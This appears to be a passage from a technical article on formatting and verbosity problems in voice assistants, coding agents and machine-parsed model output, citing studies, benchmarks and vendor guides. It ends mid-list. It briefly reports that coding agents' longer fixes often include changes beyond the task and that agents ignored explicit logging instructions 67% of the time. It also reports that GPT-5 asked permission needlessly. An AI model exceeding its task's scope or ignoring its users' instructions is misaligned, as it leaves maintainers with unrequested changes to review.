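On a screen, a reader can spot `-a` in the 75-word reply about `ls` almost at once. Spoken at a typical 150 words a minute, the same reply takes 30 seconds, and the listener hears the greeting before the answer.

Voice assistants have two main designs, and OpenAI describes both in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec. ChatGPT's "Standard" voice mode is a pipeline in which speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech engine reads it aloud. In "Advanced" mode, a single model takes in and produces audio.

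Markdown enters the pipeline when the language model writes its reply to a transcript that looks much like typed chat. The reply then goes to the speech engine, often a piece at a time so that the voice can start early. Azure Samples, a collection of example code from Microsoft, includes a step at this point to clean replies that contain Markdown.

A model that produces audio directly has no separate engine to mispronounce an asterisk, but it can still recite a long list.

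### What speech engines do with symbols

A user on the forum of Home Assistant, a home-automation project, reports that the text-to-speech engine Piper reads asterisks aloud, while the other engines they use ignore them (*Removing formatting in an LLM response*). A developer who switches engines may therefore hear symbols that were already in the text.

The table shows what can happen to each kind of formatting.

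| In the text | If the engine reads it | If software removes the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | "Star star important star star" | The emphasis disappears |
| Heading | "Hashtag hashtag hashtag costs" | The heading runs into the next sentence |
| Table | A string of values, perhaps with the bars between them | The caller can't tell which column a value came from |
| Link | A web address, piece by piece | The caller hears a label but has nothing to click |
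| Code | Names and punctuation | If the code goes too, so may the answer |
| Emoji | Its name, such as "smiling face with smiling eyes" | Usually nothing important is lost |

Many voice platforms clean the text before reading it aloud. Vapi's *voice formatting plan* describes a formatter that runs by default and turns "$42.50" into "forty two dollars and fifty cents". It removes underscores, backticks and tildes but leaves asterisks in place. Vapi's release note *Strip Asterisks from Transcribed Text with stripAsterisk Formatter* (2025) announced an optional formatter that removes them. The default formatter also deletes almost anything between angle brackets. If a caller asked which HTML tag starts a new line and the reply was "Use `<br>`", the caller would hear only "Use".

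Pipecat, a software framework for voice agents, had a *markdown text filter* with options for dropping code and tables. Its replacement removes the marks for bold, headings, quotations and code but keeps every letter and digit. It leaves links untouched because they may contain meaningful text, so the speech engine receives both the label and the web address. Code also stays, unless the developer marks it as a type of text to skip.

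Formatting also affects pauses. Deepgram's *Formatting Text for Aura-2* advises developers to read their text aloud, mark where they naturally pause and add punctuation there. List items and headings often have no full stop, so they can run together once the bullets and line breaks are removed. Deepgram's *voice agent tts controls* recommends writing phone numbers with full stops, as in "555. 867. 5309", to slow the voice down.

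Special commands for the voice can also fail. On Deepgram's Flux engine, text that contains a pause marker produces no speech and no error message. This is worse than a pronounced asterisk because the caller can't tell that a sentence is missing.

### Why removing the symbols isn't enough

At 150 words a minute, each word takes 0.4 seconds:

speaking time in seconds = 0.4 × number of words

At 150 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes two minutes to speak. Someone reading at 250 words a minute would need 72 seconds for the whole text, and most people would skip to the relevant part. A caller can interrupt or ask for a repeat, but can't look ahead for the useful sentence.

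Lists and tables also depend on their layout. Suppose a caller asks about trains and the model writes this:

    | Train | Departs | Arrives | Fare |
    |---|---|---|---|
    | Express | 09:10 | 10:45 | $42.50 |
    | Local | 09:25 | 11:40 | $19 |

With the table's bars removed, the caller hears four column names and then "express, nine ten, ten forty-five, forty-two dollars and fifty cents, local, nine twenty-five". Every word is pronounceable, but the caller has to remember the order of the columns to understand the second row. A person might say, "The express leaves at ten past nine and costs forty-two fifty. The local is only nineteen dollars, but it takes forty minutes longer." The forty minutes aren't in the table, and a filter that removes symbols can't calculate them.

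### Preferences gathered by ear

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it. GPT-4 answered 80 questions that people might ask a voice assistant, and annotators rated the answers from 0 to 2, once as text and once as audio. Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy hardly changed. The rating for length fell from 1.70 for text to 1.44 for audio, with smaller drops for the amount of information and ease of understanding. When annotators marked an answer down for its length, it was too long in 90% of cases.

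The team then collected 20,000 pairs of answers, most of them from three language models under four system prompts that varied how well the answers suited speech. Annotators never saw the text and had to hear both answers in full before choosing. The study comes close to providing the listening half of the missing experiment described earlier, but it has no matching set of choices made on a screen.

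Cho and colleagues tried prompts and training, separately and together. In their detailed prompt, they used advice from radio, such as using simple sentences and avoiding tongue twisters, and told the model not to use lists or parentheses. For tasks with many steps, they instructed it to give the first three to five steps and ask whether to continue. A longer version of the prompt also included sample answers. They trained two small open models, OLMo 7B and Falcon 7B, on the spoken preferences with DPO and PPO. The next table shows average results for OLMo and for GPT-4, which they could prompt but not train. In the table, "unspeakable characters" are symbols such as asterisks and brackets.

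| Model and condition | Words | Seconds to speak | Unspeakable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, told only that it is a voice assistant | 211 | 84 | 9.2 |
| OLMo, detailed prompt | 141 | 57 | 5.9 |
| OLMo, prompt with examples | 109 | 44 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 70 | 5.7 |
| OLMo, DPO and prompt with examples | 96 | 38 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4, no special prompt | 182 | 73 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 37 | 15 | 0.5 |
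| GPT-4, prompt with examples | 40 | 16 | 0.3 |

The first row shows that it may not be enough for a developer to mention voice in the system prompt. OLMo's prompt called it a voice assistant, but its answer still contained symbols and ran to almost a minute and a half of speech.

Listeners preferred every modified version of OLMo and Falcon to the original, by margins of 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points. DPO combined with examples did best, winning or tying about three-quarters of comparisons with the original models. It beat examples alone by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. The Falcon result could be due to chance, since each comparison used only 60 pairs. GPT-4's answers with the team's prompts won or tied 88.3% of comparisons with its usual answers.

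Shorter answers weren't always better. Falcon's answers originally averaged only 45 words, and its best version averaged 51. When asked which nation had once ruled Goa, the trained Falcon replied "Portugal", but a listener preferred a longer answer from GPT-4 that said something about Goa.

Even when prompted with examples, GPT-4 used a list or something that can't be spoken aloud in 13.6% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon. Cho and colleagues take this as an argument for training. But Falcon had a higher average count of unspeakable characters (0.8 against 0.3), so which model did better depends on the measure, and listeners still preferred GPT-4 overall. All these models are now old, and newer ones may follow such prompts more reliably.

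### Spoken answers to harder questions

A spoken answer should be short, but a model often needs to write out its working to solve a problem. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to handle this. The simplest is to read the step-by-step working aloud. Another is to tell the model that it is a voice assistant and should avoid equations and symbols. They also fine-tuned models to write short spoken answers directly. They propose keeping the working in text and having a second, smaller model rewrite it for speech, either after the first model finishes or while it is still writing.

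These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The word counts and waiting times come from the school mathematics problems, and the waiting times exclude voice synthesis.

| Method | School maths, % correct | College science, % correct | Words | Seconds to speak | Wait in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the working aloud | 85.4 | 28.3 | 195 | 78 | 0.8 |
| Prompt for speech | 83.7 | 22.8 | 102 | 41 | 0.3 |
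| Fine-tune for speech | 65.1 | 14.0 | 48 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Rewrite after the working | 85.4 | 26.0 | 44 | 18 | 7.6 |
| Rewrite during the working | 85.3 | 27.8 | 45 | 18 | 3.1 |

The prompt halved the length of the answers and made them somewhat less accurate, but on difficult questions the models tended to write out their working anyway. Fine-tuning made the answers short and much less accurate, probably because the training answers were summaries that left no room for working. A reasoning model that works in hidden text before it replies may not have this problem, though the caller would still have to wait.

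Rewriting gave the best combination of accuracy and length, but it introduced some errors. When Qwen2.5 7B worked out the answers, accuracy on college science fell from 50.7% to 47.3% after a 3-billion-parameter model rewrote them, and to 42.1% with a half-billion-parameter model.

People also listened to 60 answers and rated them on a five-point scale. On the science questions, answers rewritten during the working scored 4.07 for conciseness, compared with 3.10 for the working itself. The scores for overall quality were much closer, at 4.28 and 4.08. Paid raters who hear a few clips may be more patient than someone waiting for help on the phone.

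### Models that produce audio directly

Direct audio models can pick up chat habits from text.

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one route: developers take existing conversations between users and text assistants and have a speech engine read them out as training data. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, used another. They trained a base text model on 30,000 hours of speech, then added the difference between the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the chat-tuned and base versions of the text model:

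speech assistant = speech-trained model + (chat-tuned text model − base text model)

The text model's abilities carried over to speech. Its chat style could too, if it is part of the same difference.

Developers can write their training answers for speech instead. The prompt behind *UltraVoice* (2025), a dataset of spoken conversations, forbids parentheses and ordered lists and limits replies to 15 to 30 seconds, or about 38 to 75 words. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) includes a prompt for adapting text answers, which calls for shorter sentences and, where it helps, "light redundancy" such as "In short". Such phrases are usually unnecessary in writing, but they can help listeners, who can't reread the previous sentence.

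In tests by Woo and colleagues, the direct audio model Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 102 words on the mathematics problems, while the text model Qwen2.5 7B, given a prompt for speech, averaged 87. Qwen2.5-Omni produced far fewer characters that can't be spoken, 0.8 against 11.

A larger comparison also found no clear difference in conciseness between designs. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on 213 simulated customer-service and workplace calls. Seven were pipelines, three produced audio directly, and two were hybrids that take in audio but use a separate speech engine for output. A language model scored conciseness by how well the replies suited a listener who can't skim, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The pipelines' average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 out of 1, above the pass mark of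 0.5.

Direct audio models did better on timing, scoring 0.82 to 0.83 for speaking at the right moment, compared with 0.28 to 0.58 for pipelines. For these agents, slow or badly timed replies were a bigger problem than long ones, which is a reason to be cautious about adding a rewriting step that makes the caller wait longer.

### OpenAI's rules for voice

The October 2025 Model Spec applies the same content rules to both of ChatGPT's voice modes. Replies should be conversational, be a reasonable length for speech and avoid repeating what the user said. For example, if someone mentions that they are out walking the dog and talking to a neighbour, the model shouldn't start its reply by repeating that.

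In one OpenAI example, a user planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider. The reply labeled a violation is a bulleted list with seven headings, from the venue to "Memories", most with advice attached. The approved reply, which takes about 19 seconds to say, names the venue, guest list, food and decorations in one sentence, then asks whether the user wants a detailed list or would rather start with something specific. OpenAI objects that the bulleted list "Overloads user with detail", so the same seven items without bullets would presumably still be a violation.

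The model should usually answer a clear, self-contained question without asking a follow-up. OpenAI faults a reply about the similarities between humans and chimpanzees partly because it ends with "What do you like best about chimpanzees?" Listeners in the 2024 study seem to have been more tolerant of follow-ups. When they preferred the trained Falcon to the version with examples alone, a better follow-up question was a factor in 37% of cases. But they heard only single exchanges, and a question like "Would you like to know more?" may become tiresome when it is repeated over a long conversation.

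### Choosing a fix

| Fix | What it can improve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model it is being heard | Wording, length and structure | The model may ignore the instruction, especially on hard questions |
| Rewrite the text before synthesis | Wording, length and structure, with the original text kept for a screen | It adds a delay and can introduce mistakes |
| Strip the symbols | Pronounced marks, quickly and predictably | Length, missing pauses and the meaning of the layout |
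| Train on preferences gathered by ear | Qualities that are hard to describe in a prompt | The data are expensive, and listeners have biases too |

Most developers should probably start with a detailed prompt, since it takes little effort and also affects the content. The prompt should describe a good spoken answer, as the one from Cho and colleagues does. A filter is still useful for replies that contain formatting anyway. In the Home Assistant thread, one user found that a very stern instruction removed most of the formatting but not all.

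Another user in that thread objected to banning formatting in the original reply, because the same reply may be shown on a screen as well as read aloud. In that case, it makes more sense to rewrite the reply separately for speech, so the screen can show the train table while the voice compares the two fares.

It is harder to say how well current models adapt without detailed instructions. *VocalBench* (2025) has 50 items on spoken format, but each includes the instruction "Answer the question in spoken format". The items therefore only test whether the model follows an explicit request, as OpenAI's haiku example does.

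### When a long spoken answer is right

A short overview followed by a question saves time only if many callers don't want the full answer. Take the birthday example, and suppose that the overview and the caller's reply take 24 seconds, the full answer takes 120, and an answer about one item takes 20. If q is the share of callers who want everything and the rest choose one item, the overview is quicker on average when:

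24 + 120q + 20(1 − q) < 120

This holds when q is below 76%. A caller who asks for the causes of the First World War "in detail" has already said which group they belong to, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. OpenAI's approved answer to that question is about 180 words and takes over 70 seconds to speak. It introduces the causes one at a time, without a list, beginning with "Nationalism is a good place to start", before it reaches the assassination in 1914.

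Instructions can also need to be long. Someone changing a tyre with the phone on the ground needs every step, including the warning not to get under the car. If the assistant gives a few steps at a time and waits until the caller is ready, the instructions may take ten minutes, but the caller never has to remember more than they can use.

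## Emojis, summary files and narration from coding agents

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, writes for several readers during a single task, whereas a voice agent says nearly everything to one listener. Some of what a coding agent writes also stays in the project for years.

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop. A developer describes a task, and the model replies with a message, a tool call or both. A tool call is a structured request for the agent's software to do something, such as open a file, replace some lines or run the tests. The software does it and adds the result to the conversation, which the model uses to generate its next reply. When the work is finished, the model reports back. One sample reply in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has three parts: a summary of hidden reasoning, a message to the user that the model is about to check a live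 weather service, and the tool call, which contains a function name, a location and a temperature unit.

### Where the text goes

Most projects keep their code in a folder called a repository and use a program called Git to record its history. A commit is one saved set of changes, with a message describing it. To ask the project's maintainers to merge one or more commits into the main version, a contributor opens a pull request, which has its own description.

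Suppose an agent fixes an export function that crashes when a customer has no email address. The table shows invented examples of chat habits in each place, each paired with text that would probably be more useful.

| Place | Chat-style text | More useful text |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, during the work | "Great! Now let me read `export.py` to understand the structure." | "Found the cause: the export assumes every customer has an email." |
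| Log message | `✅ Export completed successfully!` | `exported 412 customers, 3 without email` |
| Code comment | `# Check if email is None` | `# Accounts created by phone have no email` |
| Commit message | A bulleted list of every changed line | "Handle customers without an email in export" |
| Pull request | Headings for overview, benefits and conclusion | The cause, the fix and how to test it |
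| New document | `EXPORT_FIX_SUMMARY.md` | No file |
| Final message | A recap of every step, then an offer of more help | "Fixed in `export.py`. All tests pass." |

A coding agent chooses the tool and the file name, so unlike a model that receives a bare API request, it has good information about where its text will go. Training is therefore a more plausible cause of a tick emoji in a log message than missing information. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* told annotators to check for enough comments, which could encourage a model to comment on lines that need no explanation.

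### Commit messages

The largest comparison with human work covers commit messages. For *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories and identified agents by their accounts or by the signature that Claude Code adds to its commits.

| Who wrote the commit | Commits | Median words in message | Median lines changed |
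|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2020–21 | 2,504,139 | 7 | 16 |
| People, 2023–24 | 2,509,950 | 8 | 16 |
| People, 2025–26 | 2,654,096 | 9 | 21 |
| GitHub Copilot | 27,179 | 14 | 26 |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 36 | 41 |
| Google Jules | 313 | 56 | 36 |
| Devin | 75 | 60 | 47 |
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 65 | 60 |

The median Claude Code commit message was about seven times as long as a person's. Bigger changes may need longer messages, but the median Claude Code commit changed only about three times as many lines. The gap in message length was similar within individual repositories, where typical medians were 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. Copilot's messages were much closer to human length, so coding agents don't inevitably write long ones.

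The true gap may be wider, because developers can turn the signatures off and the "people" rows include any agent commit without one. These unsigned commits might also explain some of the recent growth in human messages, although those messages were already getting longer before coding agents became available.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise agent commits after they had removed the signatures. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random agent commit above a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. One type of detector scored 0.859 from the message alone and 0.716 from the code alone. Another, which used features such as message length and the size of the change, scored 0.786 for Claude Code. That score fell to 0.543 when the researchers matched each Claude Code commit with a human one of similar size and message length, so the detector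 had relied almost entirely on those two features.

The length of a commit message doesn't show whether it is worth reading. *Lore* (2026) gives "refactor: clean up utils" as an example of a message that conveys almost nothing, and people have written many like it. It also argues that agents typically summarise the diff, the list of added and removed lines, which Git already stores. A seventy-word summary of the diff would save nobody any time, but seventy words on why an export has to accept customers without an email could save someone an hour next year.

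### Pull requests

*AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened in 116,211 repositories. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 of them. It measured each description's length and counted its headings, list items, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases per 1,000 characters.

The five agents differed in style. Codex used the most headings and lists. Claude Code and Copilot both wrote long descriptions; Claude Code used relatively many emojis, and Copilot used many code blocks. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and was the politest. The comparison had no human group, so it doesn't show whether any agent uses more emojis than people do.

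| Agent | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 0.02 hours |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 0.90 hours |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 1.95 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | 8.91 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13.0 hours |

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clearer organisation may help reviewers, since the most structured descriptions coincided with the fastest results. They also acknowledge that the changes themselves may have been simpler or better. The times in the table make it hard to believe that headings had a large effect. Codex's 0.02 hours is 72 seconds, which leaves little time to read a description and review the code, so many of those developers had probably inspected the work before the pull request existed. Cursor came second with mostly plain text, which is further evidence against structure being the main cause.

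*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. By a separate count, the author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of people's. A maintainer may still have read the description and merged the change without commenting. Many readers are now other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone had reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, and 52.9% of the human-written ones.

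*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that agents' review comments were harder to read than people's. On a reading-ease scale where higher means easier, agents' comments averaged 43 to 44 and people's averaged 67 to 73.

### Comments and log messages

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-generated files had a higher proportion of comments than human-written ones but almost the same proportion of blank lines. A comment ratio doesn't show how many of the comments merely restate the code.

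*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' fixes that passed the tests with human fixes for the same problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. For every model, more than 15% of these agents' fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human version. Two language models judged why the longer fixes were longer. They attributed the extra length to wordy code in around 60% of cases, changes beyond the task in 50% to 65%, and excessive comments or documentation in only about 20% to 30%.

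These judgements probably overstate the problem. The prompt told the judges to treat the human fix as minimal and optimal and to give at least one reason for the extra length, so they could not answer that an extra comment was useful. Even so, the ranking suggests that deleting every comment would leave most of the surplus code in place.

The complaint about emojis in log messages rests on developers' anecdotes. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging in 4,550 pull requests from 81 repositories and found that agents generally imitate the way people write logs. In 58.4% of the repositories, agents changed logging less often than people did. These figures don't measure how many messages contained emojis, but they suggest that too little logging may be the more common fault.

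### Summary files and working notes

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) reports 3,033 occasions in 557 real coding sessions when an agent searched for, read, edited or created a document. Of these, 25.1% involved agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs of checks, 35.4% involved instruction files for agents, and only 1.3% involved reference documents for programming interfaces. Agents wrote or edited documents nearly as often as they consulted them.

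Gao and Chen also found that 41.5% of 33,097 agent-written pull requests changed some documentation. This figure doesn't measure the rate of unwanted summary files, because new features often require changes to the manual and the figure doesn't separate documents that a developer requested from those that an agent added unasked. Wang and colleagues excluded all newly added files from their comparison, so their results don't measure that rate either. The claim that agents add many unrequested summaries to repositories is plausible and common, but the evidence for it so far is developers' accounts.

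### The Cursor case

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its developers tested GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI describes how they adjusted their system prompt. At first, GPT-5 wrote too much in the chat. Its status updates and end-of-task summaries were relevant but interrupted the user's work. The code that it wrote through tool calls had the opposite problem. It was good but sometimes hard to read, because it was terse and full of single-letter variable names. An invented example shows the difference:

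    # Terse
    def f(o, d):
        return [x for x in o if x.t < d and not x.p]

    # Clear
    def unpaid_orders_before(deadline, orders):
        return [
            order for order in orders
            if order.due_date < deadline and not order.paid
        ]

The two functions do the same job, but a reviewer can check the second without hunting for the meaning of `t` and `p`.

Cursor's team controlled the verbosity of chat and code separately, because a general request for brevity would have made the code worse and a request for detail would have lengthened the chat. They set the API's verbosity setting to low, which kept the chat text short. Then they added an exception to the prompt that asked for clear names, comments where needed and straightforward logic, and ended with "Use high verbosity for writing code and code tools." The exception is possible because OpenAI trained GPT-5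 to let prompt instructions override the setting in particular contexts.

GPT-5 also asked permission too often, so the team explained in the prompt that users would see its edits as proposed changes and could reject them. They instructed it to make edits without asking first and to keep the code easy to review. They had to soften another instruction, to be thorough when gathering information, which had helped earlier models but made GPT-5 search repeatedly during small tasks.

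OpenAI says the result was concise updates and much more readable code, but it gives no measurements for the change in style. Its account is a case study of a customer's success with an OpenAI product rather than a test. OpenAI repeats the advice in its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide*, where the entry "Too verbose" recommends both the low setting and Cursor's instruction about clear code.

A bias towards length doesn't explain the terse code. Some of it may have come from reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests, which pass or fail regardless of variable names. OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

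### Rules in prompts and project files

The same guide includes a prompt for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks, with a much stricter rule about comments. Before finishing, the agent must remove as many of its inline comments as possible, "even if they look normal". It may keep one only if the project's maintainers would still misunderstand the code after careful study. Cursor's users review code as it is written, so comments are more useful there than in a benchmark.

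Another rule in that prompt forbids the agent from telling users to save code to a file, as in "save this as `export.py`". That advice is helpful in chat, where the user has to copy the program somewhere, but unnecessary when the agent has just edited `export.py` itself. The agent also shouldn't print the full contents of large files it has already written.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* limits a typical answer to three to six sentences or at most five bullets. After a complicated task, the agent should write one short overview paragraph and then up to five bullets on what changed, where, the risks, the next steps and any open questions. These limits need adjusting for each model, since OpenAI warns that GPT-5.1 can be too concise as well as occasionally verbose.

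Projects write their own rules in files called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read before they start. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. The next table covers the files with rules on pull requests or commit messages and shows how many contain particular instructions.

| Requirement | Share of files with rules on that subject |
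|---|---|
| Pull request: test plan or evidence of testing | 27.2% |
| Pull request: motivation or problem | 12.9% |
| Pull request: concision, length limits or no "noise" | 9.3% |
| Commit message: standard header format | 36.7% |
| Commit message: limit on subject length | 10.0% |

These maintainers ask for particular content more often than they ask for less text. The percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the rules, and its agreement with a human reviewer on subject categories was limited.

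*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* found that agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time, and it recommends automatic checks instead. Emojis are particularly easy to check for because they occupy known ranges of character codes, so a short script can reject any commit that puts one in a source file. The same script could reject new Markdown files outside an approved folder, although someone would need a way to add a legitimate one. A script can't reliably recognise comments that restate the code, however.

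### The case for narration

Cursor's users found the updates distracting, but a developer who leaves an agent to work for an hour needs some sign of what it is doing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) includes a recording of GPT-5 building a restaurant's website in about three minutes. The model gave a short plan, did the work, summarised it and suggested next steps. OpenAI calls messages before and between tool calls "preambles". Unlike the "Sure!" that precedes an answer, they report on work in progress.

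OpenAI says in the GPT-5 guide that progress updates matter more the longer a task runs. The guide's sample prompt has the model restate the goal, set out a plan, describe each step and finish with a summary. The GPT-5.2 guide limits updates to one or two sentences, sent only when the agent begins a major phase or discovers something that changes the plan. Each update must contain a concrete result, and the agent shouldn't announce routine actions such as reading a file.

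A rough calculation favours the narrower rule. Suppose that an agent works for an hour, and that with probability p it misunderstands the task in the first ten minutes. A developer who notices immediately saves the other 50 minutes. If each update takes five seconds to read, 12 updates take one minute, and reading them is worthwhile when:

50p > 1

That needs only a 2% chance of a misunderstanding to be worthwhile. If the agent instead announces each of 200 tool calls, reading the announcements takes almost 17 minutes, and the chance has to exceed 33% to justify it. Few developers would read all 200, so they might miss the one that mattered.

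Narration may also improve the model's work. OpenAI reports that requiring detailed progress messages improves GPT-5's performance on agent tasks when it runs with minimal hidden reasoning. Cutting those messages could therefore make the work worse, much as shortening spoken answers did when it left models no room to work through the problem. An application can instead let the model write the messages and hide most of them until the user asks to see them.

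### Keeping reports out of the repository

Summary files can also help people supervise agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that has built a data pipeline might provide a Markdown file explaining, for instance, how it handled missing values. A person could check that decision in a minute, but finding it in the code might take much longer. If the agent has built a web page, they recommend showing the page itself.

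Notes can also carry information from one session to the next. An agent starting a new session has no record of which approaches failed earlier unless its input includes one. Gao and Chen report that agents do open notes they wrote themselves, but how much this improves the work is less clear. Both they and Zarzycki describe mixed results from studies of instruction files, a related kind of document.

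Neither use requires a permanent file in the repository. A supervisor needs the summary only while deciding whether to accept the work, and an agent resuming the work needs the notes only until the task is finished. If the files stay after that, they will probably become outdated as the code changes, and a later agent may treat an abandoned plan as a current one. An agent can keep its notes in a folder that Git ignores and delete them at the end. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench prompt includes a similar instruction to check which files have changed and revert any scratch work.

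Some of the content should be moved instead of deleted. If the agent discovers that accounts created by phone have no email address, that fact belongs in a code comment, because the next person to edit the function will need it. How the agent tested the fix belongs in the pull request. The approaches it tried first can stay in the chat, unless one looks so obvious that somebody is likely to try it again.

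## Preambles and code fences in output that software must parse

A coding agent can put its remarks in one place and its code in another. A program that calls a model through an API often gets back a single piece of text and has to parse all of it. Suppose a shop's software reads customers' emails and needs the order number from each, and whether the customer wants a refund. The prompt asks for JSON, and the model replies:

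    Here is the JSON:

    ```json
    {"order": 4127, "refund": true}
    ```

Both facts are right, but Python's JSON parser stops at the "H" with the error "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)". Without the first line, the parser stops at the first backtick with the same message. Without the opening fence as well, it reads the whole object but fails at the closing fence with the error "Extra data". The first line, the opening fence or the closing fence alone is enough to make parsing fail.

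OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* shows similar wrappers in real output. GPT-5 mini received the prompt "Output a Python program that sorts an array of 1000000 random numbers" at three verbosity settings. The lowest setting produced no preamble but kept the code fence, although the guide calls the result "a plain script". The middle setting produced an introductory sentence, a fence and closing notes. The highest produced no fence but several paragraphs of introduction and advice. Python would reject all three as source files. Nothing in the prompt indicated that software would parse the output, so the wrappers were arguably correct under OpenAI's Model Spec.

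### How rare faults add up

Many applications make a series of calls in which each step uses the result of the one before. If a fraction f of calls fails, and the failures are independent, the chance that a chain of n calls contains at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of calls return output that the software can't parse, and failures are independent, a chain of 20 calls has about an 18% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99^20). With 100 calls, the chance is 63%. To keep failures below 1% of 20-call chains, no more than about one call in 2,000 can fail.

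If the software retries each failed call and the retry also fails 1% of the time, only one call in 10,000 fails twice, and the share of broken 20-call chains drops to 0.2%. In practice, retries help less than this because a prompt that produced a code fence once is likely to produce it again, especially if the developer has set the model to always choose its most probable token.

### Instructions and clean-up

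Telling the model to omit the preamble is the weakest remedy, because the model may not comply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests instructing the model to respond directly, without openings such as "Here is...", but also advises developers to strip out any preamble that still appears.

How well instructions work depends on the model and the task. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) put a JSON Schema (a standard way to list fields and their types) in the prompt for 21 models, without enforcing it. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched it 99.97% of the time. If a program chained 20 independent calls and needed every one to match, 40% of chains would fail at the median model's rate and 0.6% at GPT-5.4's. On long meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 matched the schema 87% of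 the time, so 94% of chains would fail.

The next remedy is to accept the wrapper and remove it. In Python, two lines are enough for the shop's reply:

    start = reply.index("{")
    data, end = json.JSONDecoder().raw_decode(reply, start)

This code finds the first opening brace, reads one complete object and ignores everything after it. If it succeeds, the result is valid JSON, but it may not be the right JSON. Suppose an email mentions two orders and the model returns a list:

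    [{"order": 4127}, {"order": 4128}]

The code skips the square bracket, returns the first order and drops the second without an error. It also fails if the preamble contains a brace. Deleting every code fence from a reply is no safer, because a fence may be part of the data, for example when a field holds a Markdown document. Clean-up code works best when the developer knows what kind of value to expect and checks the result afterwards.

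### Starting the reply for the model

A developer can also prefill the reply by writing its first few characters and having the model continue from there. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide with examples for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer supplies an opening brace so that Claude skips the preamble. The program adds the brace back to the output before parsing it.

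Prefilling suits this problem because chat training changes the start of an answer most, as Lin and colleagues found. Once the reply has begun with a brace, the model is unlikely to continue with "Here is the JSON". But prefilling guarantees only the characters that the developer wrote. The model can still leave out a field, make a syntax error or add an offer of further help after the object.

According to Anthropic, requests that prefill the final reply now return an error on Claude Mythos Preview and on all models from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards. Earlier models still accept them, but the only one on Anthropic's current list is Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are unnecessary, and it recommends schema enforcement for fixed formats. After an upgrade, an application that depends on prefilling will fail on every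 such call, so the problem is easy to notice. Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can still prefill, because they control all the text that goes into it.

### JSON mode and tool calls

JSON mode is an API setting that developers use to request a JSON object and nothing else. It prevents greetings and code fences, but it doesn't let developers specify the fields. If a shop's software looks for `order` and the model writes `order_number`, the JSON is valid but the program still fails.

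In *OpenAI*, a blog post from August 2024, Willison notes that early versions of OpenAI's JSON mode and function calls did not guarantee valid syntax, though in his experience they usually worked. Tools for open-weight models, such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp, could already provide that guarantee.

With a tool call, the developer describes a function and its parameters, and the API returns the model's arguments separately from any message to the user, so a greeting in the message doesn't end up in the data. But an ordinary tool call doesn't guarantee the right types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but may receive `"two"` or `"2"` instead of `2`. Strict mode prevents both errors by enforcing the schema.

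GPT-5 models can send raw text to a custom tool, which helps when the tool needs code rather than JSON. OpenAI demonstrates this by asking for the area of a circle whose radius is the number of r's in "strawberry". GPT-5 mini sent a short Python program with no greeting or code fence. But the program's last line builds the result without printing it, so a tool that returns only printed output would run the program and return nothing.

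### Constrained decoding step by step

The strongest remedy works inside the model's generation process. Before the model writes anything, software converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. Generation then repeats these steps:

1. Track the grammar state, which records how far through the rules the output has got.
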